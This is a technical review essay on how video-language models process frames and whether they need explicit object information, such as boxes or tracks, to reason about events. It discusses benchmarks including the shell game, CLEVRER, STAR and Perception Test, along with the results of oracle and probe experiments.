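# Object grounding and temporal reasoning in video-language models

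## How a video-language model reads a video, and what object grounding means

A video-language model is an AI system that takes video frames and text, usually a question, and answers in text. Most of these models join a visual encoder, which turns the frames into lists of numbers, to a large language model, which predicts text one piece at a time. Developers build them for uses such as video search, sports analysis, assistive devices and household robots. Researchers disagree about whether such a model can understand events without identifying the individual people and objects involved and following them from frame to frame. They also disagree about how much a model's weak perception of fine detail limits its understanding of a whole video.

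The shell game illustrates the problem. Three identical cups stand in a row, with a ball under the left one. Someone swaps the left and middle cups, then the middle and right cups, then the left and middle cups again. The first swap moves the ball to the middle and the second moves it to the right. The third doesn't move it, so the ball ends up under the right cup. Anyone who missed the second swap would think it was under the left cup.

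The shell game takes very little memory, because the player only has to remember one location and update it after every swap (researchers call this state tracking). It is harder to see where the ball went at the start and which two cups changed places in each swap. No single frame contains that information, and the final frame shows only three cups that look the same. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, turned the game into a test for video models and gave a condition for when sampled frames are enough to solve it. Between one frame and the next, each cup must move less than half the smallest distance between any two cups. Each cup is then closer to its own old position than to any other cup's, so a viewer can match the cups across frames. If the cups move further than that, matching them becomes guesswork. The swaps in their videos last two seconds,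 so they put the minimum sampling rate at one frame per second.

### From frames to an answer

*Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how an open model from the Allen Institute for AI processes a video. The model samples two frames per second, up to a cap of 128 frames for most of its training and 384 in the last training stage and in use. If a video is too long for that rate, the model spreads the maximum number of frames evenly over the whole length. *Penguin-VL* (2026) describes the same rule for a different model. At 384 frames, an hour-long video gets one frame every 9.4 seconds, so four two-second swaps could take place between neighbouring frames.

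Next, Molmo2 shrinks each frame to a square of 378 by 378 pixels, distorting its shape if necessary, and cuts the square into patches 14 pixels wide. The visual encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of about a thousand numbers. The encoder is a vision transformer, a network that repeatedly updates each patch's vector using all the others, so each vector also carries information about the patch's surroundings.

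A connector then reduces the amount of data by merging each three-by-three block of neighbouring patches into one vector, a step called pooling. A small network called the projector converts each vector into a visual token, which has the format the language model uses for words and is processed in the same way. Pooling leaves 81 visual tokens per frame. Clark and colleagues count 83, presumably because they include two markers.

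Finally, the language model receives the tokens frame by frame, with a written timestamp for each frame, followed by the question, and generates the answer. Each visual token represents a square region of a frame and has no object label, so the network itself has to link the region that contains a cup at second four to the region that contains it at second five.

Other models vary the design. *MOSS-Video-Preview* (2026) keeps the visual features outside the text sequence, and the language model accesses them through separate cross-attention layers. A more consequential variation is to merge every two frames into a single grid of tokens before the encoder. In *Tokenize Moments, Not Frames*, Zhao, Liu and Kong (2026) inspected the weights of 16 open models and found that eight do this, including several generations of Alibaba's Qwen-VL. The weights for the earlier and later frames are almost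 identical, so the grid encodes something close to the sum of the two frames.

That does little harm when the two frames look alike. In long videos, however, frames two to three seconds apart resemble each other hardly more than frames from unrelated videos, so the tokens superimpose two different scenes. Zhao and colleagues reversed the order of the two frames in every pair in such videos, and accuracy on Qwen3-VL and GLM-4.1V changed by no more than 0.6 points. Giving each frame its own grid, which doubles the number of tokens, raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.8 points on three models. In the shell game, if one frame of a pair comes from before a swap and the other from after it, their sum is nearly the same in either order, and the model has to recover the order from neighbouring pairs.

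### The token budget

Pooling reduces the number of tokens the model has to process. A frame 378 pixels wide holds a grid of 27 × 27 = 729 patches. Pooling them in two-by-two blocks leaves 14 × 14 = 196 tokens if the model treats the odd row and column as blocks of their own, or 13 × 13 = 169 if it drops them. *Tango* (2026) lists 32 frames of 196 tokens each for LLaVA-OneVision and 64 frames of 182 tokens each for LLaVA-Video, two widely used open models. An hour of video at one frame per second has 3,600 frames, so even after pooling to 196 tokens per frame, a single question about it requires about 700,000 tokens.

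Shrinking a frame also leaves fewer pixels for small objects. A cup that is about 100 pixels wide in a full high-definition frame, which is 1,920 pixels across, is only 20 pixels wide in the shrunken frame.

| Stage | Tokens per frame | Width of one cell | Cells spanned by the cup | One hour at one frame per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 729 | 14 pixels | 1.4 | 2.6 million tokens |
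| 2 × 2 pooling | 196 | 28 pixels | 0.7 | 706,000 tokens |
| 3 × 3 pooling | 81 | 42 pixels | 0.5 | 292,000 tokens |

After pooling, the cup fills less than one cell, and two cups close together can share a token. The model may still distinguish them, because a vector of a thousand numbers can record that a region contains two cups and which of them is on the left. But details of several objects have to fit in the same vector, and the encoder and connector determine which details are kept before the language model has processed the question.

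In *Inference Compute-Optimal Video Vision Language Models*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2025) describe how a developer must divide a fixed amount of computing among the size of the language model, the number of frames and the number of tokens per frame. Some models use only one token per frame. In *Harnessing Object Grounding for Time-Sensitive Video Understanding*, Wu, Sridhar and Tripathi (2025) consider that enough for naming the overall activity but not enough for tasks that depend on detail within the frame.

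Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *LLaVA-Video*, measured the trade-off between frames and detail. They trained versions of their model on clips of up to 30 seconds, giving each version a different mix of the two, and tested all of them on four sets of questions. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Frames | Tokens per frame | Total tokens | NExT-QA | Perception Test | EgoSchema | Video-MME |
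|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 729 | 23,328 | 79.4 | 69.5 | 58.3 | 59.1 |
| 110 | 169 | 18,590 | 82.0 | 68.3 | 59.1 | 60.4 |
| 440 | 64 | 28,160 | 81.6 | 67.2 | 59.4 | 60.2 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that, up to a point, adding frames helps more than adding detail. This holds on three of the benchmarks, but on Perception Test, which they use to assess fine-grained perception, accuracy drops with every cut in detail. The differences are small throughout, but they suggest that the best balance between frames and detail depends on the question. Frames matter more for working out what a film is about, whereas a question about a cup needs both.

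Clark and colleagues found a similar pattern with a stronger model. They gave Molmo2-8B either 128 frames with 3 × 3 pooling or 332 frames with 5 × 5 pooling, keeping the total near 10,600 tokens. The coarser version gained 0.6 points on long videos and lost 1.4 on short ones. In a separate experiment, they trained a smaller model with 4 × 4 pooling instead of 3 × 3. Its question-answering score fell from 64.8 to 64.3, while its score for detailed captions, which measures agreement with human descriptions, fell from 39.5 to 37.0. They explain the difference by saying that the usual video benchmarks are rather high-level and seldom require small details.

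If that is correct, a respectable benchmark score is weak evidence of how well a model perceives small things. Results on pruning are consistent with this. *Enhancing Visual Token Representations for Video Large Language Models* (2026) lists four methods that discard 70 per cent of the visual tokens in LLaVA-Video-7B and lower its scores by between 2.4 and 6.4 points across three benchmarks. The scores may have fallen no further because the discarded tokens mostly repeated the others, or because few of the questions depended on anything small, but we can't tell which from the scores alone.

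### Three meanings of "without object-level grounding"

Object-level grounding means linking a word or a reasoning step to a particular object at a particular place and time in the video. The claim that a model works without it can mean three different things.

It can mean that the model gets only frames and a question, with no object information such as boxes, outlines or labels. Wu and colleagues do supply object information. In one version of their system, the prompt lists each object with a time, a class name such as "man" and the corners of a box around it, which takes about 42 tokens per object. Another version replaces that description with a single object token.

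The claim can also mean that the model doesn't write out any object information, as when it replies only "the right cup". Molmo2 can write this information out. When asked to track something, it produces a list of times, object numbers and coordinates, and each object keeps the same number from frame to frame. Liu and Lee trained a version of Molmo2 to write such paths before answering.

It can also mean that the model has no internal representation of individual objects, so nothing in its features distinguishes one cup from the cup next to it. This is a much stronger claim, and we can't settle it by examining the model's inputs and outputs.

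Grounding can be present in a model's input, internal features or output without being present in the other two. A model that receives only frames and replies in three words may still have tracked the ball internally, so the claim that "it works without grounding" may be true of its input and output but false of its features. A model can also write out a tidy sequence of positions that has nothing to do with the video. Liu and Lee report fluent accounts of swaps that never happened.

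### Bottlenecks, oracle tests and probes

When a model picks the wrong cup, it may have misseen a swap or failed to update the ball's location correctly. The bottleneck is the part whose improvement would raise the final score most. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model identifies each swap correctly 80 per cent of the time and then updates the ball's location correctly 95 per cent of the time. Leaving aside errors that happen to cancel, its chance of getting through three swaps is (0.80 × 0.95)³, or 44 per cent. Perfect updating would raise that to 51 per cent, while perfect seeing would raise it to 86 per cent, so seeing is the bottleneck. With large, slow cups and a complicated rule for moving the ball, the bottleneck could easily be updating instead. Because the bottleneck depends on both the model and the task, it makes little sense to look for a single bottleneck in video understanding.

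One way to estimate these percentages for a real system is an oracle test, which replaces one part of the system with correct information and measures how much the result improves. Wu and colleagues ran one on LITA-13B, a model for temporal localisation, which means finding when an event starts and ends. The score is the average overlap between the predicted and true time spans, where 100 is perfect. With the video alone, LITA scored 23.0. They then added correct object information from existing annotations to the prompt. The score rose to 23.7 with a list of object names, 26.5 with names and timestamps, and 27.6 with names, timestamps and boxes.

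Correct object information helped but left most of the error in place. The gain could overstate or understate how much the model needed that information. The annotations covered only four or five frames per video, and more than half of the improvement came with the timestamps. If annotators tended to label frames in which something was happening, the list of times may have hinted at the answer, and the oracle would have given the model more than correct object information. On the other hand, LITA had no training on such lists, and a model that cannot use correct information will show no gain from it, even if it needs it.

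Researchers can instead examine a model's internal features with a probe, a small classifier trained on those features to test whether they contain some piece of information. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to decide from a frozen image encoder's vectors for two patches whether both belonged to the same object. Always answering "different" would score 72.6 per cent. On the encoder DINOv2-Large, the probe reached 90.2 per cent, although DINOv2 learns from images without any object labels. It reached 82.9 per cent on CLIP, which learns from pictures and their captions and is closer to the encoders in most video-language models. On MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches, it reached only 76.3 per cent. These results show that some encoders learn an implicit representation of objects without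 being explicitly trained to do so.

*Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) points out a well-known weakness of probes. A sufficiently flexible probe can fit structure that the features do not make readily available, and the result then reflects the probe more than the model. Singal repeated the measurement with three kinds of probe and still found the signal, but it had limits. The probability that the probe links two patches of the same object fell from 0.69 when they were close together to 0.44 when they were more than fifteen patches apart. The probe was also 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes, which makes three identical cups an especially hard case.

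The encoder seems to use the same-object signal as well as contain it, because performance on later tasks declined when Li and colleagues removed the signal from the encoder's features. But their experiments covered only still images and encoders on their own. They did not test entity association, which is recognizing that a cup in one frame is the same cup in the next, or whether a language model later in the pipeline uses the signal when it answers.

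### Three views

One view is that video-language models need explicit object information, either in the input or in their own written reasoning steps, to reason reliably about events. Another is that general visual features and a capable language model are enough, because the model learns internally what it needs to know about objects during training. A third is that models recognise objects well enough in single frames but miss how those objects change from one frame to the next.

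Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "without grounding". Evidence that an encoder separates objects on its own is about what its features contain, so it does not contradict evidence that boxes in the prompt improve answers. The diagnosis that models miss change over time also does not identify which component is at fault. Nguyen (2025) argues in *Video Understanding*, a doctoral thesis, that current models rely on spatial knowledge, with the assumption that it will carry over to time. Nguyen considers the interface between the encoder and the language model the crucial component, and this interface can work without boxes.

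The views differ on what would help with the cups. If models lack explicit object information, correct boxes or written paths should help a lot. If general features suffice, better training on plain frames should eventually help as much. If the difficulty is change over time, correct boxes in separate frames should help little until something connects them.

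## The view that models need explicit information about objects

The case for explicit object information starts from the idea that events are made up of changes in objects. *Action Genome* (Ji, Krishna and colleagues, 2019) treats an action as a series of such changes, including changes in how the objects relate to the person acting. Someone who sits down on a sofa is first next to it, then in front of it, then sitting on it. Someone who picks up a book goes from not touching it to holding it. If this view is right, a model that has lost track of the person or the book cannot work out the action.

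Ji and colleagues draw on cognitive science experiments in which people watching the same video divided it into events at similar points. They expect two benefits from describing actions as sequences of relations between people and objects. A model that detects a person moving in front of a sofa could predict that the person is about to sit. It could also learn to recognise sitting down from only a few examples, because the sequence of relations stays the same when the person and chair change.

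*Towards Long-Form Video Understanding* (Wu and Krähenbühl, 2021) argues that a model that learns how one frame relates to the next is working with the wrong units. Each frame is a flat projection of the scene from wherever the camera happens to be, and the objects in the scene act on one another while their projections do not. *Object-Centric Representation Learning for Video Question Answering* (Dang, Le and colleagues, 2021) argues that a network with unstructured features tends to pick up surface patterns that happen to give the right answer, and that objects give it a better basis for reasoning.

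These arguments make it plausible that a model needs information about objects, but they don't show that the information has to be explicit, in the form of boxes, tracks or object tokens. A model's ordinary features might already contain it, and Li and colleagues, using probes, found some of it in image encoders. The case for explicit information also requires empirical evidence that ordinary features hold too little of this information, or hold it in a form the language model can't use. Most of the evidence comes from adding object information to a model and measuring the gain.

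### Colliding objects

*CLEVRER* (Yi, Gan and colleagues, 2019) introduced the test that supporters of this view cite most often. It has 20,000 five-second synthetic videos of cubes, spheres and cylinders colliding on a tabletop. The questions are descriptive (what happened), explanatory (what caused it), predictive (what will happen next) and counterfactual (what would have happened without one of the objects).

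Yi and colleagues ran a network called MAC twice, once with ordinary video features and once with features that also marked each object's outline, colour, material and shape. They also built NS-DR, which detects the objects, simulates their motion with a learned physics model and answers each question by running it as a small program. A year later, *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning* (Ding, Hill and colleagues, 2020) introduced Aloe, which gives a transformer one vector per object per frame. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly, and a multiple-choice question counts as correct only if the model judges every option correctly.

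| System | Descriptive | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 29.2 | 8.1 | 25.5 | 10.3 |
| MAC, video features | 85.6 | 12.5 | 16.5 | 13.7 |
| MAC, object features added | 86.4 | 22.3 | 42.9 | 25.1 |
| Aloe, grid features instead of objects | 74.9 | 66.1 | 58.3 | 32.4 |
| Aloe, object vectors | 94.0 | 96.0 | 87.5 | 75.6 |
| NS-DR | 88.1 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 42.2 |

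Object features barely changed MAC's descriptive score, but they nearly doubled its explanatory and counterfactual scores and raised its predictive score from below chance to well above it. Yi and colleagues concluded that object-centric representations are "essential for the causal reasoning tasks". But another network with object features, TVQA+, scored 48.9 on predictive questions and only 4.1 on counterfactual ones, which is below chance. NS-DR needed its physics model to work out where objects would have gone, because a record of their actual motion doesn't include that information.

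Aloe's results are better evidence for the view, because Ding and colleagues changed only the units that the transformer processed. When they replaced the object vectors with features from a grid of image regions, the counterfactual score fell by more than half. Yet Aloe had no labelled boxes or tracks. A network called MONet learned to divide frames into objects without labels, and the order in which it listed the objects could change several times during a video, so the transformer had to infer which vectors belonged to the same object. The experiment supports giving a model one vector per object, but not the stronger claim that someone has to specify what and where the objects are.

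More recent work on the same videos is more cautious. In *Causal-JEPA*, Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) call object-centric representations useful but "not sufficient", because a model can learn how each object moves by itself and ignore how the objects affect one another. During training, they hid most of the history of some objects so that the model had to infer it from the others. Hiding four of the seven object vectors raised the counterfactual score from 47.7 to 68.8, with the same object encoder in both cases.

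### Objects in real videos

Results on real videos have supported this view less strongly. Ji and colleagues built *Action Genome* from Charades, a collection of about 10,000 home videos. Annotators took five frames from each action, drew boxes around the objects involved and recorded relations such as "behind", "looking at" and "holding". Each frame's annotations form a scene graph, a diagram with objects as points and relations as the lines between them.

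Adding scene graphs to an action-recognition model raised mean average precision from 42.5, the best earlier model's score, to 44.3 when the system predicted the graphs itself and to 60.3 when it used the annotators' graphs. The score reaches 100 when the model ranks every correct action first. Ji and colleagues take the difference between the results with predicted and annotated graphs as a sign of how much better graphs could help.

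I would not read the whole 16 points that way.

The annotators knew the name of the action before they drew anything, and they marked only the objects involved in it. Their list of relations included "drinking from" and "sitting on", so a graph with a person, a cup and "drinking from" practically contains the action's name.

*STAR* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark first presented in 2021, contains 60,000 multiple-choice questions generated from graphs of this kind. The questions ask what a person did, what they did before or after something else, what they will do next and what they could do. To find out where a system fails, Wu, Yu and colleagues built one from separate parts and ran oracle tests, in which they gave it the correct annotations. The scores below are averages over the four kinds of question.

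| System | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Correct objects, relations and action graphs | 100.0 |
| Correct objects and relations, predicted action graphs | 44.0 |
| Correct objects, everything else predicted | 38.2 |
| Everything predicted | 30.7 |
| ClipBERT, a video model without object graphs | 36.8 |
| BERT, a language model without the video | 31.5 |
| Random answers | 24.9 |

The perfect score was guaranteed, because the correct answers came from running programs on those same graphs. In the second row, the system had every object and relation correct but still lost 56 points when it had to work out for itself how they combined into actions. This is a problem for the argument from events to objects, since a system can have the right objects and still not recover the event. With everything predicted, the system did slightly worse than a language model that never received the video, and ClipBERT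 beat it by six points without any object graphs.

Other researchers represented objects without symbolic graphs. Wu and Krähenbühl's Object Transformer detects and tracks people and things through a film clip, then represents each appearance by a vector that combines its looks, position, time and identity. It beat a short-clip network and a frame-based model on seven of nine tasks, which included identifying the relationship between characters and predicting how many people would like the clip on YouTube. However, most of the benefit seems to have come from including people. Adding other objects improved results on three tasks, made no difference on one and worsened results on five, and accuracy at naming the director fell from 58.9 to 48.6 per cent. Those comparisons come from single training runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

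Dang and colleagues condensed the whole history of each tracked object into one vector, called its résumé. With the same reasoning module, résumés scored higher than grid features by 1.8 points on one set of real videos, 0.2 on another and about 2 on synthetic ones. The system also kept a vector for the whole frame, to make up for objects that the detector missed. Removing that vector from a smaller version lowered the score by 1.8 points. *Object-Region Video Transformers* (Herzig, Ben-Avraham and colleagues, 2021) went further, adding detected objects to the usual patch tokens instead of replacing them.

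### Boxes for a language model

All of these systems predate the now-standard design, which combines a visual encoder with a large language model. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the view on that design in *How Can Objects Help Video-Language Understanding?* Their system, ObjectMLLM, gets its boxes from two existing vision models. YOLO-World, an object detector, finds objects in one frame per second. SAM 2, a tracker, follows the objects found in the first of those frames through every frame of the video. At each later detection frame, the system discards any new box that overlaps substantially with one already being tracked and starts tracking the rest.

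The language model then receives a list of object names, each followed by times and boxes. Tang and colleagues compared two ways of presenting a box. The first is to write its four coordinates as whole numbers from 0 to 100, which takes nine text tokens including spaces and brackets. The second is to convert the coordinates into a single vector with a projector.

An invented example shows what the numbers add. Suppose a captioning model describes one frame per second of a video, and every caption reads "a red cube and a blue sphere on a grey surface". Each caption is correct, and together they say nothing about motion. The tracker's boxes might look like this, with the left, top, right and bottom edges in that order:

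| Second | Red cube | Blue sphere |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [20 45 30 60] | [70 45 80 60] |
| 1 | [20 45 30 60] | [50 45 60 60] |
| 2 | [20 45 30 60] | [31 45 41 60] |
| 3 | [12 45 22 60] | [29 45 39 60] |
| 4 | [4 45 14 60] | [28 45 38 60] |

For two seconds the cube stays still while the sphere moves left, 20 units in the first second and 19 in the next. At second 2 the sphere's left edge is one unit from the cube's right edge. After that the sphere nearly stops and the cube starts moving left at 8 units per second. The sphere has almost certainly hit the cube, and a language model can work this out by comparing numbers, without any visual features.

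Text worked better than projected vectors. On CLEVRER-MC, a multiple-choice version of some of the CLEVRER questions, a model that received only names and boxes scored 77.6 with text and 64.9 with projected vectors. With one eighth of the training data, the scores were 63.8 and 44.5. Text probably worked better because the language model had already learned how numbers work from ordinary text, including that 31 is close to 30, whereas it had to learn what projected vectors mean from the new training examples.

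Tang and colleagues checked some other explanations. Adding layers to the projector left its score at about 65, and giving it nine tokens per box, as many as the text version uses, lowered the score to 63.4. So neither the projector's size nor the number of tokens seems to be the problem. The gap shrank from 19 points to 13 as the training data grew, which suggests that projected boxes might catch up with enough data. Wu, Sridhar and Tripathi also try to make the compact format work, using a single token per object.

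The compact format matters because describing boxes in text uses many tokens. Tang and colleagues capped the box text at 1,000 tokens per video, enough for about 110 boxes without names or times. Ten objects would reach that limit in 11 frames. *BoxTuning* (2026) criticises ObjectMLLM for this token use and instead draws coloured boxes and motion trails on the frames, with a short text key to the colours. Tang and colleagues had also tried drawing boxes on frames, without trails, and scored 59.7 on the Perception Test benchmark, compared with 63.5 for text.

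### What the boxes added

Tang and colleagues used five benchmarks. Besides CLEVRER-MC and STAR, these were Perception Test, whose questions are often about how objects move and are arranged, and NExT-QA and IntentQA, which deal more with human actions and the reasons for them. They fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B, a language model from 2024, on different combinations of inputs. They took the captions from six frames per video and the video features from ten.

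| Input to LLaMA3-8B | CLEVRER-MC | Perception Test | STAR | NExT-QA | IntentQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video features | 40.3 | 59.6 | 59.7 | 70.7 | 68.2 |
| Captions | 47.8 | 62.4 | 60.1 | 76.6 | 75.7 |
| Boxes with names | 77.6 | 63.5 | 59.1 | 63.7 | 66.2 |
| Captions and boxes | 75.5 | 65.7 | 64.4 | 76.6 | 75.6 |
| Captions, boxes and video features | 75.4 | 63.9 | 62.9 | 76.2 | 75.0 |

Boxes gave a very large advantage on CLEVRER-MC and a small one on Perception Test. On NExT-QA, boxes scored 13 points lower than captions, and adding them to captions made no difference. This strong result for captions is one reason other researchers think general descriptions may be enough.

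Part of the benefit came from the names. With names but no coordinates, the model scored 59.8 on CLEVRER-MC, 60.0 on Perception Test and 58.8 on STAR. Adding the coordinates raised the score by 17.8 points on CLEVRER-MC, 3.5 on Perception Test and only 0.3 on STAR.

When Tang and colleagues replaced the tracked boxes on STAR with the annotators' boxes and retrained the model, its score rose from 59.1 to 78.9. The same change added only 3.3 points on Perception Test, which also has boxes drawn by people. The tracked boxes on STAR were fairly accurate, so Tang and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from which objects the annotators chose. STAR's annotators marked only the objects of interest, and the questions came from those annotations. As with *Action Genome*, the correct boxes give the model information about which objects matter as well as where they are.

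### Whether explicit objects are necessary

Tang and colleagues conclude that explicit integration of object-centric representation "remains necessary". The table above is a poor test of that conclusion because the video features were at a disadvantage. LLaMA3-8B had no previous training on images or video and had to learn to use the features from each benchmark's own training data. VideoLLaMA2-7B, a video-language model from 2024, provides a fairer test because it had already trained on 100 million video-language examples. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned it on each benchmark with and without text boxes.

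| Input to VideoLLaMA2-7B | CLEVRER-MC | Perception Test | STAR | NExT-QA | IntentQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 67.9 | 66.0 | 66.5 | 79.8 | 76.7 |
| Video and boxes | 77.6 | 66.6 | 67.2 | 78.5 | 75.5 |
| Difference | +9.7 | +0.6 | +0.7 | −1.3 | −1.2 |

On CLEVRER-MC, boxes outperformed LLaMA3's video features by 37.3 points, but their advantage was only 9.7 points against a model with proper video training. The comparison is rough because the two language models differ, but it suggests that about three quarters of the original gap came from poor use of the video rather than a lack of boxes. The gains on Perception Test and STAR are small enough that another training run might erase them, and boxes slightly lowered scores on the last two benchmarks.

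The remaining 9.7 points are still substantial. VideoLLaMA2 with video and boxes scored exactly what LLaMA3 scored with boxes alone, so the video seems to have added nothing to the boxes. But the system that used boxes also had extra training. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned its detector, YOLO-World, on each benchmark's object annotations, including 60,000 images for CLEVRER, while the video-only model was trained just on questions and answers. Some of the gain may come from those annotations, and a model that used them to train its visual encoder might not need boxes in the prompt.

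The experiment shows that boxes helped one 7-billion-parameter model on one synthetic benchmark. To show that boxes are necessary, someone would have to show that better video training cannot close the gap, or prove that some task is impossible without boxes, as Liu and Lee try to do for tracking identical objects.

### Where the view holds up

The view is most convincing for questions whose answers depend on where objects are and how they move. On CLEVRER-MC, LLaMA3 correctly answered 96.5 per cent of questions about the properties of a moving object when given boxes, against 50.0 per cent with captions. The scores were 80.0 and 50.5 for counting moving objects, and 93.5 and 62.5 for whether an object was present. In Perception Test, the boxes also improved the model's answers about whether the camera was moving, whether a pile of objects was stable and how many things someone had taken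 out of a bag.

Even there, having the information did not guarantee that the model would use it. An object's direction of motion follows directly from its coordinates, but the model answered only 54.5 per cent of questions about direction correctly. Tang and colleagues point out that its training data contained no such questions. The model got 63.5 per cent of counterfactual questions right, although these require some physics as well as positions.

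Boxes are much less useful when the answer depends on what something looks like or what a person is doing. The model with captions and boxes couldn't tell whether mugs were upside down or whether shoelaces were tied normally. In one NExT-QA video, the boxes showed that an adult and a dog were present but not what the adult was doing, and a caption supplied the answer. Tang and colleagues tried to fill this gap by attaching a visual feature to each box, but the score on Perception Test barely changed (63.3 against 63.5).

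Some current supporters of this view have turned to long videos, in which an object may be out of sight by the time the question is asked. *StateTrace* (2026) stores object positions, spatial relations and events in a searchable memory, and *R4DSG* (2026) records each change in an object's position relative to a fixed landmark, with a timestamp. *Tracking the Truth* (2026) presents object-based methods as a remedy for the limits of whole-frame features. A written record is a sensible way to answer questions such as where someone left their keys half an hour ago, provided that the tracker tracked the keys correctly.

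That condition was easy to meet on CLEVRER, where no two objects in a video share the same shape, material and colour. A tracker that loses the red metal cube can find it again by its appearance. The three cups in the shell game look the same, so the tracker can't tell them apart this way. If it confuses two of them during a swap, the language model will receive coordinates that lead to the wrong cup.

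## The view that general visual features and language are enough

The opposing view is that a large visual encoder and a capable language model are enough without a detector or tracker, and leaving those out avoids their mistakes. The language model may work from the encoder's features or even from a written description. Supporters of this view can agree that events consist of changes in objects and dispute only whether someone has to mark those objects.

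Supporters of this view also point out that drawing boxes on video takes people a long time, while text and unlabelled video are abundant. If general training gives a model most of the ability it needs, more of that training may be a better use of effort than building a tracker.

### Answering from captions

The most extreme version of the view discards visual features. A captioning model describes the video, and a language model answers the question from the description alone. *Vamos* (2023) tested this on five benchmarks, including NExT-QA, IntentQA and a task in which the model predicts what the person wearing a camera will do next. Text was competitive on all of them, and adding visual features brought little or no gain. On EgoSchema, a test of long first-person videos, the system outperformed the strongest video-language model of the time by 66 per cent without any training on that benchmark.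 LLoVi, another system from late 2023, also captions short clips and leaves the reasoning to a language model. In line with this, Tang and colleagues found that captions did better than boxes on NExT-QA.

These results may arise because captions contain nearly everything that matters in a video, or because most of the benchmark questions are about things that a captioner would mention anyway. The captioner usually describes the video before receiving the question, so it may leave out the motion on which the answer depends, as with the cube and the sphere. The small benefit from visual features is also ambiguous, because the language model may have used them poorly, as LLaMA3 did in the experiments with boxes.

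### Objects inside the encoder

The less extreme version keeps the visual features and relies on the encoder to separate objects by itself. The probes of Li, Salehi and colleagues support this for still images. In another experiment, they made a picture with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the early layers of DINOv2, the probe linked patches that looked alike. In the middle layers, it linked patches of the same car and separated even the two identical cars. In the later layers, it increasingly treated all the red cars as one object. Li, Salehi and colleagues suggest that the network uses position to tell lookalikes apart and discards it once it is no longer needed.

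If so, a connector that takes features only from the last layers could miss a distinction the encoder made in its middle layers. Taking features from those layers as well might preserve the distinction without requiring boxes.

They also replaced the encoder's same-object signal with a correct one based on human annotations, which raised the score for outlining individual objects only from 35.1 to 37.0. Shuffling the encoder's signal among the patches lowered the score to 28.2. On that task, at least, the encoder's own signal was nearly as useful as the correct one.

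The probe has the most trouble with objects of the same class when they are small. On a second set of photographs, Singal found that its disadvantage on such pairs was 10.5 points overall but 27.8 points for objects covering fewer than 24 patches. A cup one and a half patches wide is well within that range.

Video adds the problem of recognising the same object across frames. *LeJEPA* (2025) shows that the attention maps of an encoder trained without outlines can follow a foreground object through a video. This is encouraging, but a prominent object against a background is the easy case. *Rethinking Temporal Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning* (2026) compared a method that finds objects separately in each frame with SlotContrast, a method designed for video. The score measures how well the predicted grouping of pixels matches the true objects, with 0 for chance and 100 for a perfect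 match. Within single frames, the per-frame method scored 41.7 and SlotContrast 41.9. Over whole videos, where an object had to keep the same identity, they scored 12.1 and 32.1. Finding objects in each frame therefore leaves most of the work of matching them across frames undone. An encoder or language model might do this matching internally, but these scores give no reason to assume that it happens automatically.

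### An encoder trained on video

Most of the encoders discussed so far process one image at a time. V-JEPA 2, from Meta, learns from video by predicting the features of hidden regions from the rest of the clip. It uses no captions or object labels at this stage. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) compares it with three image encoders by attaching each to the same language model, Qwen2-7B, and training all four combinations on the same 18 million examples of images and videos with text. The encoders stayed frozen during this training.

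| Encoder | Perception Test | MVP | TemporalBench | TVBench | TOMATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (images only) | 67.1 | 22.4 | 26.8 | 47.6 | 32.0 |
| SigLIP 2 (images and captions) | 72.4 | 26.2 | 25.7 | 48.7 | 33.2 |
| Perception Encoder (images and captions) | 72.3 | 26.7 | 27.5 | 51.6 | 34.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 (video only) | 72.0 | 31.1 | 33.3 | 55.9 | 37.0 |

The last four benchmarks focus on change over time. MVP, for example, uses pairs of nearly identical videos with different answers, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. V-JEPA 2 led on all four and scored about the same as the best encoders on Perception Test. With a larger training set of 88.5 million examples and Llama 3.1 8B as the language model, it scored 44.5 on MVP and 40.3 on TOMATO, ahead of the other models of up to 8 billion parameters in the comparison.

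This is good evidence that an encoder can learn about motion without object labels. V-JEPA 2's lead may come partly from its higher resolution, because it processed frames 512 pixels wide, compared with 384 for SigLIP 2 and 448 for Perception Encoder. The complete model also learned about objects from the text in its later training. The comparison had no version with boxes, so it can't show whether boxes would have helped further.

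### Blaming the language model

Video-language models do badly on simple questions about time, and if their visual features are good enough, something else must be the cause. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Reasoning Transfer from Text to Video*, blamed the language model. They examined two 2024 models, LongVA-7B and VILA-8B, on very simple videos. Some joined clips of a person, a cat and a flower in different orders. Others showed a flower opening, the same footage backwards, or a still picture growing brighter or darker. The questions included which item came first and in which part of the video the cat appeared.

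They tested the parts of each model separately:

- The complete model received eight frames and a multiple-choice question.
- The language model received the same question with captions of the frames, written by GPT-4o.
- A probe received the visual tokens, after their conversion to the language model's format, and sorted the videos into categories such as "cat, then person" and "person, then cat".

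The probe exceeded 90 per cent in most cases, while the complete models struggled to reach 70 per cent. On questions about order, LongVA's score fell by 41.8 points and VILA's by 51.1 when the number of joined clips rose from two to three. The language models missed many questions whose answers were stated directly in the captions, and they did no better than chance on changes in shape or brightness. Language models with more than 70 billion parameters did much better on the same captions, so the captions must have contained enough information.

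Li, Liu and colleagues concluded that the language model was the main bottleneck. The failure on captions supports this conclusion, but the comparison with the probe is less fair than it looks. The probe had at most six categories to choose from and, unlike the language models, had trained on videos of exactly these kinds, usually hundreds per category. Its task was also easy, since anything that can recognise a cat in the early frames and a person in the later ones can tell which came first. A high score shows that the tokens record what each frame contains and where it comes in the sequence, but not that they record which of two identical cups moved.

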